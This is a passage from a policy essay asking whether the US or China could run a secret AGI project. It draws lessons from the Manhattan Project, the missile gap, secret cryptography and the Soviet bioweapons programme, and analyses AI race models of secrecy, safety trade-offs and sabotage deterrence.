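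Some of this work would pass both tests. If a national laboratory trains a model of materials or proteins on its own machines, the government decides when the training starts and stops, and keeps the result. But a model that predicts how an alloy behaves is far from AGI. Where the mission relies on private partners' general models, the government is again a customer. The mission would become more relevant to AGI if its agents proved good at AI research as well as chemistry.

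The mission also includes defence work, although it is under civilian control. The Department of Energy designs and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and the June memorandum requires it to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission. A government that wanted to build AGI in a state laboratory would probably turn to the department first, because it already has supercomputers, scientists with security clearances and long experience of keeping secrets. The published plans do not describe such a project.

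### What is known about China

Chinese documents show that the state wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces, which is different from having a secret military project to build AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a research centre, opened in 2020 with the city government's support. Its name is weak evidence of a secret military project, because the Chinese term is broader than the English "AGI". The institute works openly on general AI and publishes papers. If the state controls the institute's training runs and keeps its models, the institute is a small civilian government project.

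The Chinese armed forces appear to buy AI much as the Pentagon does. Reuters reported in 2025 that the military had issued procurement notices for tools using models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. These purchases would not pass the first test, which depends on formal authority, but formal authority may matter less in China. A company there would find it very hard to refuse an order from the Communist Party to stop a training run or hand over a model, so the state could take the lead without first setting up a new project.

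This is an inference about what the party could do, but American officials often go further and infer what it is doing. A defence bill amendment that the House Rules Committee posted in June 2026 would create a Pentagon cell to monitor China's progress in "developing artificial general intelligence" for military and intelligence use. The amendment assumes that China is trying to do this but offers no evidence. Trump's June memorandum tells the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. Both documents show that Washington wants to know more, but neither is evidence that it has found a Chinese AGI project.

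China's shortage of advanced chips makes a very large secret project less likely there than in the United States, because the armed forces would have to take chips from companies that already have too few. A smaller project is quite possible. Much less is publicly known about the Chinese military than about the Pentagon, which has to deal with courts, reporters and hostile legislators, so the absence of evidence for a secret project is a weaker sign in China's case that none exists.

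### What a hidden programme would leave behind

Open sources cannot rule out an unacknowledged programme in either country, but a very large one would probably leave several signs.

| Sign | What a large project might do | How it could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing researchers | Hundreds of specialists leave their jobs, stop publishing or take work that they cannot describe | They get clearances but stay with their present employer |
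| Chip purchases | Suppliers send hundreds of thousands of chips to an unnamed buyer, and other customers wait | A contractor or cloud company places the orders |
| Power demand | A guarded site needs new substations, generators and cooling | From above it looks like any commercial data centre |
| Money | Secret or vaguely described budgets grow without explanation | The United States publishes only the totals of its intelligence budgets |

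In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A secret AI project would be harder to detect this way, because companies already discourage their best researchers from publishing. Rival companies would still notice if many leading researchers suddenly left, because they compete to hire these people and would quickly ask where they had gone.

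A modest project would be much easier to hide. One hundredth of the budget in Berg and Ho's calculation, or about $2.4 billion a year for three years, would pay for a training run of roughly 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, about three times the largest known in July 2025. Scaling down their power estimate gives about 30 megawatts, which a single ordinary data centre can use. American intelligence budgets total more than $100 billion a year, so they could hide the spending. Such a project could have produced a strong model by 2025 standards. It would probably trail the companies now, unless its researchers had found a much better method, which satellite images and budget analysis could not reveal.

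A government-led project would be hardest to find inside a company that already builds frontier models, because the researchers would keep their jobs and the chips and power supply would already be in place. If a classified agreement allowed officials to halt the company's training runs and copy the weights, the work would be government-led, but none of the signs in the table would need to appear. Outsiders would probably learn of it only if an employee talked or someone obtained the agreement.

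## What earlier secret programmes did to public debate

Earlier secret government programmes offer some evidence of what secrecy does to public debate. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from the public until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Americans argued publicly for years before their country's missile build-up around 1960, but the argument relied on secret estimates that proved wrong. British intelligence made a major discovery in cryptography and kept it secret, and academics later made the same discovery and published it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

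### Who knew about the bomb

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people. Atomic Archive's *The Bomb Goes Public* compares the project's plant, payroll and workforce with those of the American car industry. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, because General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, told each group only about its own problem. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) describes how the government gave more than 1,000 people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, three weeks to leave their homes, then built a closed city of 75,000 on their farmland.

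Congress paid for the project while knowing almost nothing about it. At first officials used money Congress had approved for other army work. When they needed more in 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson went to the leaders of the House with General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, who organised the government's wartime science. By Pry's count, seven legislators learned of the project, three in the House and four in the Senate. Groves recalled that the House leaders approved at once and agreed to tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question the relevant items.

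That year's army spending bill contained $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says she read the floor debates on the bill and found nobody asking what the money was for. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein's complaint that her article on the subject contained errors and mostly repeated what scholars already knew, but her account of the hidden money agrees with Groves's.

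Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who inspected military sites at his own expense, kept asking to see Oak Ridge but got in only after Roosevelt's death. A reporter seems to have heard the secret from one of the seven, but House Speaker Sam Rayburn told him that a good American would not write about it, and he didn't. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in defence contracts, also started asking questions, but Stimson persuaded him to stop.

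Truman became vice-president in January 1945 but did not know that the atomic bomb project existed until Roosevelt died on 12 April, according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a history from the US Department of Energy. His predecessor as vice-president, Henry Wallace, had known the secret as a member of the small group that set atomic policy. On 24 April, Stimson (1945), in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, asked for a meeting about "a highly secret matter". He had mentioned it once but not pressed it because the new president was so busy. The next day, less than 15 weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, he and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, notes that Stimson concentrated on the large political problems and plainly did not regard the bomb as just another weapon.

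### A race without a rival

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the secrecy around nuclear research that later shut him out. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet for years. In 1939 he urged other physicists to stop publishing on fission. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German effort and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. Roosevelt approved full-scale work that month. At about the same time German leaders decided against a comparable effort because they thought a bomb would take too long to affect the war.

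The Americans were slow to accept that they had no rival. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, but Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while any serious doubt remained. In February Stimson told congressional leaders that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the first American test.

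Much of the Manhattan Project's secrecy was meant mainly to hide the work from the Germans, according to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). That reason disappeared with Germany's defeat, but the secrecy continued. The project's purpose had also changed, from insurance against a German bomb to preparing an attack on Japan, which had no bomb. Vannevar Bush had warned Roosevelt in 1943 that using the weapon against Japan would be a different matter. Congress and the public could not discuss the change because they did not know about the project.

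The work continued partly for reasons other than secrecy. By late 1944 even scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target. Only one of them, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason. The others had spent years on the problem and were close to solving it, and the war with Japan was still killing Americans. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later became a critic of nuclear weapons, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

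### The Franck Report

The best-known dissent was *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written in June 1945 by seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard. They wrote that for five years they had been a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science, and they expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

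Franck and colleagues also thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of the weapon. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They thought the United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. They pointed to polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas even if it would shorten the war, and doubted that an informed public would support being the first to use the bomb.

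The argument was almost over by the time the scientists finished their report. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes that on 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, had concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told his staff about the committee's findings the next day, and Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* traces the scientists' report, dated 11 June, to that briefing. The surviving original is marked as one of six copies. A military censor later inked out a whole sentence and softened the statement that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone" by removing the reference to tacticians. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition that Szilard had organised, but it never reached Truman.

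The scientists may have misjudged the public. American newspapers had reported the firebombing of Tokyo in March without causing much protest, and a Gallup poll taken days after Hiroshima found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. But respondents answered as the war was ending, after their government had told them that the bomb was ending it. A debate in June, with a demonstration of the bomb as one of the options, might have gone differently. The poll is weak evidence of what the public would have chosen before the bombing, but it gives good reason to doubt that openness would have stopped it.

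### The debate after Hiroshima

The government also controlled how the secret came out. Officials worked for weeks on the statement that Truman issued on 6 August, according to Prologue Magazine, the National Archives' journal. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, a technical history "calculated to satisfy public curiosity without disclosing any atomic secrets", according to Atomic Archive. Pry notes that the report still helped Soviet engineers to separate uranium isotopes.

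Debate quickly followed. In October 1945 the administration supported a bill for a new atomic energy commission, which Groves and other project leaders had helped to draft. The bill allowed military officers to serve on the commission and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Under questioning, Groves agreed that Congress would be "out of the picture" except when it voted money. The House committee at first held only one day of hearings, but it added another after protests from scientists who could now speak in public. Szilard testified against the bill on the added day. Some of these scientists founded the group that became the Federation of American Scientists.

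The Senate set up its own committee under Brien McMahon, which questioned the project's scientists in November and December. Its bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put civilians in charge and created a permanent committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the work. Public deliberation had therefore changed the law within a year, but it came too late to affect the decisions to build and use the bomb. The act still kept much of the technology secret through the "born secret" rule.

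### The defenders' view

Defenders of the wartime secrecy can point out that a public debate in 1942 would have revealed to Germany that the Allies thought a bomb was possible. *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes leaders who saw the need for secrecy almost from the start, and chose the army to run the project partly because the army could enforce it. The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan. Advance debate about the attack on Japan would also have deprived the United States of surprise.

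Pry also calls the claim that Congress played no role a myth. The seven legislators came from both parties and held senior positions. Bush later wrote that Congress put billions into the bomb because its members trusted these leaders, who in turn trusted Stimson. On this view, voters had delegated the decision to Congress, which had delegated it to a few of its members. The administration also began planning for normal oversight before the war ended.

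This is a strong defence of keeping the bomb's design secret, and of keeping the project itself secret while a German bomb seemed possible, but a weaker defence of how the government decided to use the bomb. The seven legislators knew enough to approve the money, but nothing in Pry's account shows them examining the intelligence on Germany, the choice of target or the scientists' objections. Officials could also have briefed Truman in January without revealing anything to Germany.

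The secrecy also didn't work against every rival. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) counts more than 1,500 investigations of leaks. Stalin knew about the project before Truman, who would have to decide whether to use the bomb, because Soviet agents had already been reporting on it for years.

The Federation of American Scientists describes the Manhattan Project as the template for later secret programmes, with their hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress. The historian Garry Wills traces the modern growth of presidential power to the bomb. Aftergood (2010), in *Bomb Power and the Roots of Government Secrecy*, finds that thesis provocative but not always clear or consistent.

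### The missile gap

Americans argued about nuclear missiles in public, but much of the evidence was secret. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. A secret study for President Eisenhower, the Gaither Report, warned in November of a coming "missile gap", and its conclusions soon leaked to the press. By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA thought that the Soviet Union might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. That many could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

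That summer Ellsberg first worked at RAND, which then did most of its research for the air force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* he recalls analysts working through the night on how to prevent a surprise attack. They thought they understood the danger better than Congress, the public or even the president. Ellsberg and a young colleague did not join the generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

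Army and navy analysts gave much lower estimates, but these had less influence. Eisenhower also doubted that there was a gap, partly because U-2 spy plane photographs of parts of the Soviet Union had not shown a large missile force. He would not reveal the flights to win the argument. The frightening estimates leaked, so the public heard them but not the best evidence against them. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, won the presidency, and in March 1961 asked Congress to speed up the American missile programmes.

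The intelligence agencies drastically cut their estimate of Soviet missiles that September, after satellites photographed more of the Soviet Union. Ellsberg remembers the new figure as four missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. The declassified text gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, so he may have merged it with other intelligence, but the United States was ahead by either figure. The government kept the estimate above Top Secret, but in October a deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that America had the larger force.

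The build-up continued even then, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles. The false estimate cannot fully explain it. The air force wanted the missiles, many members of Congress supported them, and a president who had campaigned on the gap could not easily reverse course. Soviet secrecy also contributed, because outsiders could not check Nikita Khrushchev's boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

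Ellsberg concluded, "My clearances had been my undoing." He meant that access to secrets had made him and his colleagues more confident in a mistake, because they thought critics without clearances did not know the facts. This is one participant's account, written decades later, after he had turned against the whole enterprise. It still bears on closed oversight, because cleared legislators and inspectors may make the same errors as the officials they are checking if they see the same estimates.

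### Secret and open cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The receiver publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key, the only one that can decrypt it. In the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

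Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis showed that it was possible, Clifford Cocks found a method based on primes, and Malcolm Williamson found a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the method of agreeing on a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then published the method based on primes. None of the Americans knew about the British work, which GCHQ made public only in December 1997, about a month after Ellis died.

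GCHQ's American counterpart, the NSA, hid an even longer lead in differential cryptanalysis, a technique that attacks a code by tracking how small changes to the input affect the output. IBM's researchers discovered it while designing a code for the government and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Shamir and Eli Biham later rediscovered and published it.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lead |
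|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| Encryption based on large primes | 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | At least 16 years |

These gaps are the best evidence that a state can stay ahead of open research for years without outsiders noticing. They also show that a secret organisation can fail to benefit from its own discovery. GCHQ made little use of public-key methods at first, partly because computers were slow and its customers already had ways of distributing keys. Academics and companies saw that the same mathematics could let people sign documents electronically and, later, shop online.

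The NSA also tried to slow open research. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to a professional society for engineers, warning that publishing or presenting work on cryptography might break arms export rules. On a lawyer's advice, Hellman presented two of his students' papers at a conference that autumn so that he would bear the legal risk instead of them. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, then withdrew it after a public outcry. The agency eventually settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers before publication. Its wartime predecessors had employed most of the people who understood cryptography, but by then many experts worked at universities, and the agency could not make them stop their work.

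Public debate about codes began sooner because the agencies were not the only experts. When the government adopted IBM's code as a national standard in 1977, Diffie and Hellman argued that its 56-bit key was too short, because they thought a rich intelligence agency could search all 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. The critics were right about the key, and in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found one in under three days. The NSA had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key, and for years outsiders also suspected that it had planted a weakness elsewhere in the design, because nobody could tell them why the agency had approved it. That part of the design actually protected the code against differential cryptanalysis.

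### The Soviet biological programme

In the Soviet case, governments had already debated biological weapons and agreed to ban them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited their development, production and stockpiling, but set up no inspectorate. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Soviet leaders signed the treaty, but they assumed that the Americans were cheating and expanded their own work.

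Much of the Soviet biological weapons programme took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, yet many Soviet diplomats who defended the country's record did not know about it. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation, but some Western scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who later led the study that traced the deaths to the plant.

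Public discussion of the programme became possible mainly because insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's size. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it privately but kept Pasechnik's revelations from the public, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued after the treaty, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and later published a memoir.

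Soviet citizens could not have debated the programme freely even if they had known about it, so the case shows little about secrecy in a democracy. It is relevant to agreements that ban a technology, because the Soviet state hid a forbidden programme inside a legitimate industry for nearly two decades, and foreign governments that suspected it needed defectors to learn how big it was.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

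The government was the only buyer of atomic bombs, and no civilian wanted weapons-grade uranium, so it could conceal the whole industry without taking a product away from anyone. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people, who already have opinions about the technology. A classified project could hide how far its best system had advanced, but not that the technology exists. In this respect AGI is closer to cryptography than to the bomb, and the public would start with far more knowledge than Americans had in 1945.

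Advanced chips are the nearest thing to uranium in AI, but thousands of businesses buy them. GCHQ's mathematicians needed little more than pencil and paper to make their discovery, so a secret discovery about how to train models might stay hidden as long as theirs did, even if the machines needed to use it became known.

However, people can see a large building without knowing what it is for. Those living near Oak Ridge could see a new city of 75,000 people, and Engel knew that something expensive was going on there, but they did not know its purpose. A data centre's purpose is no easier to see from outside.

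The war also helped Groves, because the press accepted censorship and legislators deferred to Stimson. Franck and colleagues expected secrecy to weaken once scientists scattered in peacetime, and AI researchers are already scattered among rival companies. Pry thinks today's partisanship might make it impossible for Congress to repeat the trust it showed in 1944. Many people on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that a modern legislator would leak such a secret, but she is less sure. In her experience, senior members of the security committees tend to be discreet, and few others would hear about it.

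Several lessons still apply despite these differences because they depend on how officials handle secrets and very little on physics. Briefing a handful of legislators can secure money without much scrutiny. A project can continue after the threat that justified it has gone, as the bomb project did, and outsiders cannot object if they never knew the reason for it. Experts inside a project may see the danger clearly but have nobody to tell except the officials who have already decided. Classified evidence can also mislead the people who have it, and nobody else is able to correct them. A classified contract with one AI company could produce all of these problems, even without a secret weapon city.

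Public debate caught up quickly with the atomic bomb, and that may be the part of the nuclear story least likely to repeat with AI. Americans could argue about atomic energy in 1945 and 1946 because the weapon was still scarce, and the Franck Report predicted that a substantial stockpile would take another five or six years to build. If AI systems improve as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, a debate that began when the government announced its success, as the atomic debate did after Hiroshima, would have much less time to change anything.

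## Whether secrecy makes a race safer or more dangerous

Even if secrecy shuts out the public, it might make a race between states safer. A state that knows its rival is close behind may skip safety tests to stay ahead, and might be more careful if it didn't know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Other researchers have since changed the model's assumptions, and in some of their versions secrecy makes the race more dangerous.

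### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Five quantities describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ also measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When it is high, teams are usually far apart, and skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.
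- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, the loss a team suffers if a rival succeeds. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, so more safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

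Suppose two teams are racing, each has a capability between 0 and 1, and enmity between them is total. The risk of disaster then depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, and both choose the same safety level *s*, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by about one point, and each win is worth *s*. But the cut also makes its AI one point more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is one half, so the risk of failure is 50 per cent.

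If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. A team with capability *c* and safety level *s* that expects its rival to follow this rule wins with probability 2(*c* − *s*), so its average payoff is 2*s*(*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* = *c*/2. When both teams follow the rule, the more capable one wins. Its capability is the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the risk is about 67 per cent.

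If both teams know both capabilities, the trailing team will give up almost all its safety if that lets it win, because total enmity means it sees losing as no better than a disaster. To stay ahead, the leader can keep only as much safety as it has lead. That lead is the gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1, which averages one third, so the average risk of disaster is again about 67 per cent.

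These answers match the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. In this example, though, the whole increase comes from each team learning about itself. The formulas give different results under other assumptions:

| Assumptions, with two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
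|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, total enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, total enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity of one half | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's position raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent when capability matters twice as much, but lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent when the teams are only half as hostile.

Government secrecy cannot recreate the safest case, in which no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that case in 2013, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A modern project tests its own models constantly, and secrecy hides the results only from others. For a classified project, the relevant comparison is therefore between the last two columns, and either can be safer.

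Reducing enmity helps in every case, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder this by making trust harder to build. How hostile the rivals are depends partly on what they think AI can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in a decisive advantage from AI the "dominance doctrine". A government that holds this belief should put enmity close to 1. James Fearon gives reasons for a lower figure in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another, so the country that came second could still defend itself.

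The risk also depends on the number of teams. If µ = 1, enmity is total and everyone knows everything, the risk with five teams instead of two is about 83 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. This is an argument for a single national project, but not for making it secret.

The model's central assumption, that teams move faster by sacrificing safety, has some support. In the same collection, Miles Brundage reports that AI companies now typically give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods might explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that companies would then be fixing more of the known faults before release, yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Making a model safer does not always slow a company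 down, however, because a coding model that misleads its users less is also a better product.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make research less predictable. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

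1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

Here *m* is the race's "decisiveness". When *m* is zero, the outcome is pure luck. As *m* grows, the race approaches the original model, in which the slightest lead guarantees victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62 per cent when it is 5 and 73 per cent when it is 10.

A race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that luck matters less, because the same shortcut then raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know how close their rivals are. States compete less if they discover that the gap is large, but have a reason to cut corners if they discover that it is small. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains them little, so this knowledge makes the race safer overall.

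For one set of values (µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues find that mutual knowledge is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. When *m* is about 6, a side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. The added danger from mutual knowledge at higher values of *m* can be small. With luck removed, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 per cent whether or not the two sides know each other's capability.

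Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive towards the end, once researchers know what to build and the remaining work is engineering. This is the strongest support these models offer for a secret AGI project, because its defenders are mostly thinking of the final stage. But it only supports hiding how near the project is to success, and only if the race really is close. Governments can also misjudge how decisive a race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could lead governments to take risks for almost no gain.

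The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a trailing state tests its systems too, and one of those tests could go wrong. If both states' safety counts equally and enmity is total, each state gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. In the two-team example where neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each would choose a safety level of one quarter instead of one half, and the risk of disaster would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Secrecy could make this worse if it stopped a state from learning how its rival's tests had failed.

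Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with history. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower prioritised the delayed American programme. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded two months later. South Africa completed its first nuclear weapon in 1979 but hid its arsenal, and did not provoke a race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers do not try to catch up. Argentina and Brazil are among them, although both have the technical ability to build a bomb.

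The cases fit the model but do not test it. South Africa had no close competitor able to race it. Most states that stayed out of the nuclear race had also signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and could expect strong international pressure if they broke it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also include the missile build-up around 1960, but much of that was a race to accumulate existing weapons, which they distinguish from a race to develop a technology.

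### When states are wrong about each other

In all the cases so far, states either know a rival's true capability or know exactly how uncertain they are about it. Real governments can be confident and wrong, as American officials were about the German bomb and Soviet missiles.

A false belief about a rival's capability can be more dangerous than accurate knowledge of it. Suppose enmity is total, the leader's capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.3. A leader that knows this can choose safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk. If bad intelligence leads it to believe the rival's capability is 0.8, it cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent, although it would have won anyway. If it instead believes the rival's capability is 0.1, it will choose safety of 0.8. The rival can then win with safety just below 0.2, so the risk is more than 80 per cent.

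Officials who do not want to miss a threat are probably more likely to overestimate a rival than to underestimate it. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail to build one. They argue that the Soviet Union, whose leaders were boasting at the time, might have avoided the missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

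Studies differ on whether a state that correctly believes it is behind takes more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that it does, at least in a simplified race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the choice over time and finds that the trailing state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Intelligence reports that a rival has fallen behind are therefore reassuring unless the rival is both highly hostile and still fairly capable.

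Sarah Kreps, in her paper in the Perry World House collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She therefore favours a fast race with moderate openness, in which companies and governments can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each has used, but not their code. She admits that a state might put itself at a disadvantage if it were the only one to disclose this information.

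Kreps worries mainly about war through miscalculation, while Armstrong and colleagues worry about accidents caused by haste. The same disclosure could reduce one danger and increase the other. For example, proof that two countries were nearly level might make each less likely to attack out of a mistaken fear that it had already lost, but more likely to skip tests.

### Publishing safety methods and publishing code

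Developers can be open about some things and secret about others. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers separately the effects of sharing source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations. Openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrives. To win, a developer might then have to forgo any safety method that caused a delay or limited performance.

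The two-team model helps to explain the difference. Published source code can narrow the leader's lead. If the code raised the weaker team in the last example from 0.3 to 0.8, the leader could maintain safety of only 0.1 without losing its lead, just as if bad intelligence had misled it. A published safety method lets every team take precautions with less loss of speed. If both teams adopted a method that halved the speed lost per unit of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. With total enmity and all capabilities known, the risk would fall from 67 to 42 per cent.

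Bengio warns that some safety work could also help a rival catch up. Bostrom calls his own analysis preliminary, but it does not support classifying a whole project because one part of it is dangerous to share. He favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. Openness might also prevent a small group from monopolising AI, a danger that the race models leave out.

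### The threat of sabotage

In these models, the trailing state can only work faster or take more risks, but in practice it could also attack the leader's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running the AI company Scale AI.

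In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, and do so if necessary, to stop the rival from turning its lead into lasting dominance. A state that expects this has less reason to try for dominance. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think that an effort this large would be hard to hide, so secrecy would not protect it from sabotage.

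On this view, secrecy could be dangerous even when it partly works. A rival that can watch a project from the start has time to complain, bargain or threaten, but one that discovers it near the end may have time only to attack. A rival that suspects a hidden project but cannot tell how advanced it is might also attack when the project is nowhere near success.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if covert sabotage stopped being feasible, deterrence would have to rest on threats of military attack, which are much less stable. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller adds that a small, deniable attack is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, because the attacker hopes to remain unidentified. Such an attack may also do too little damage to stop a project.

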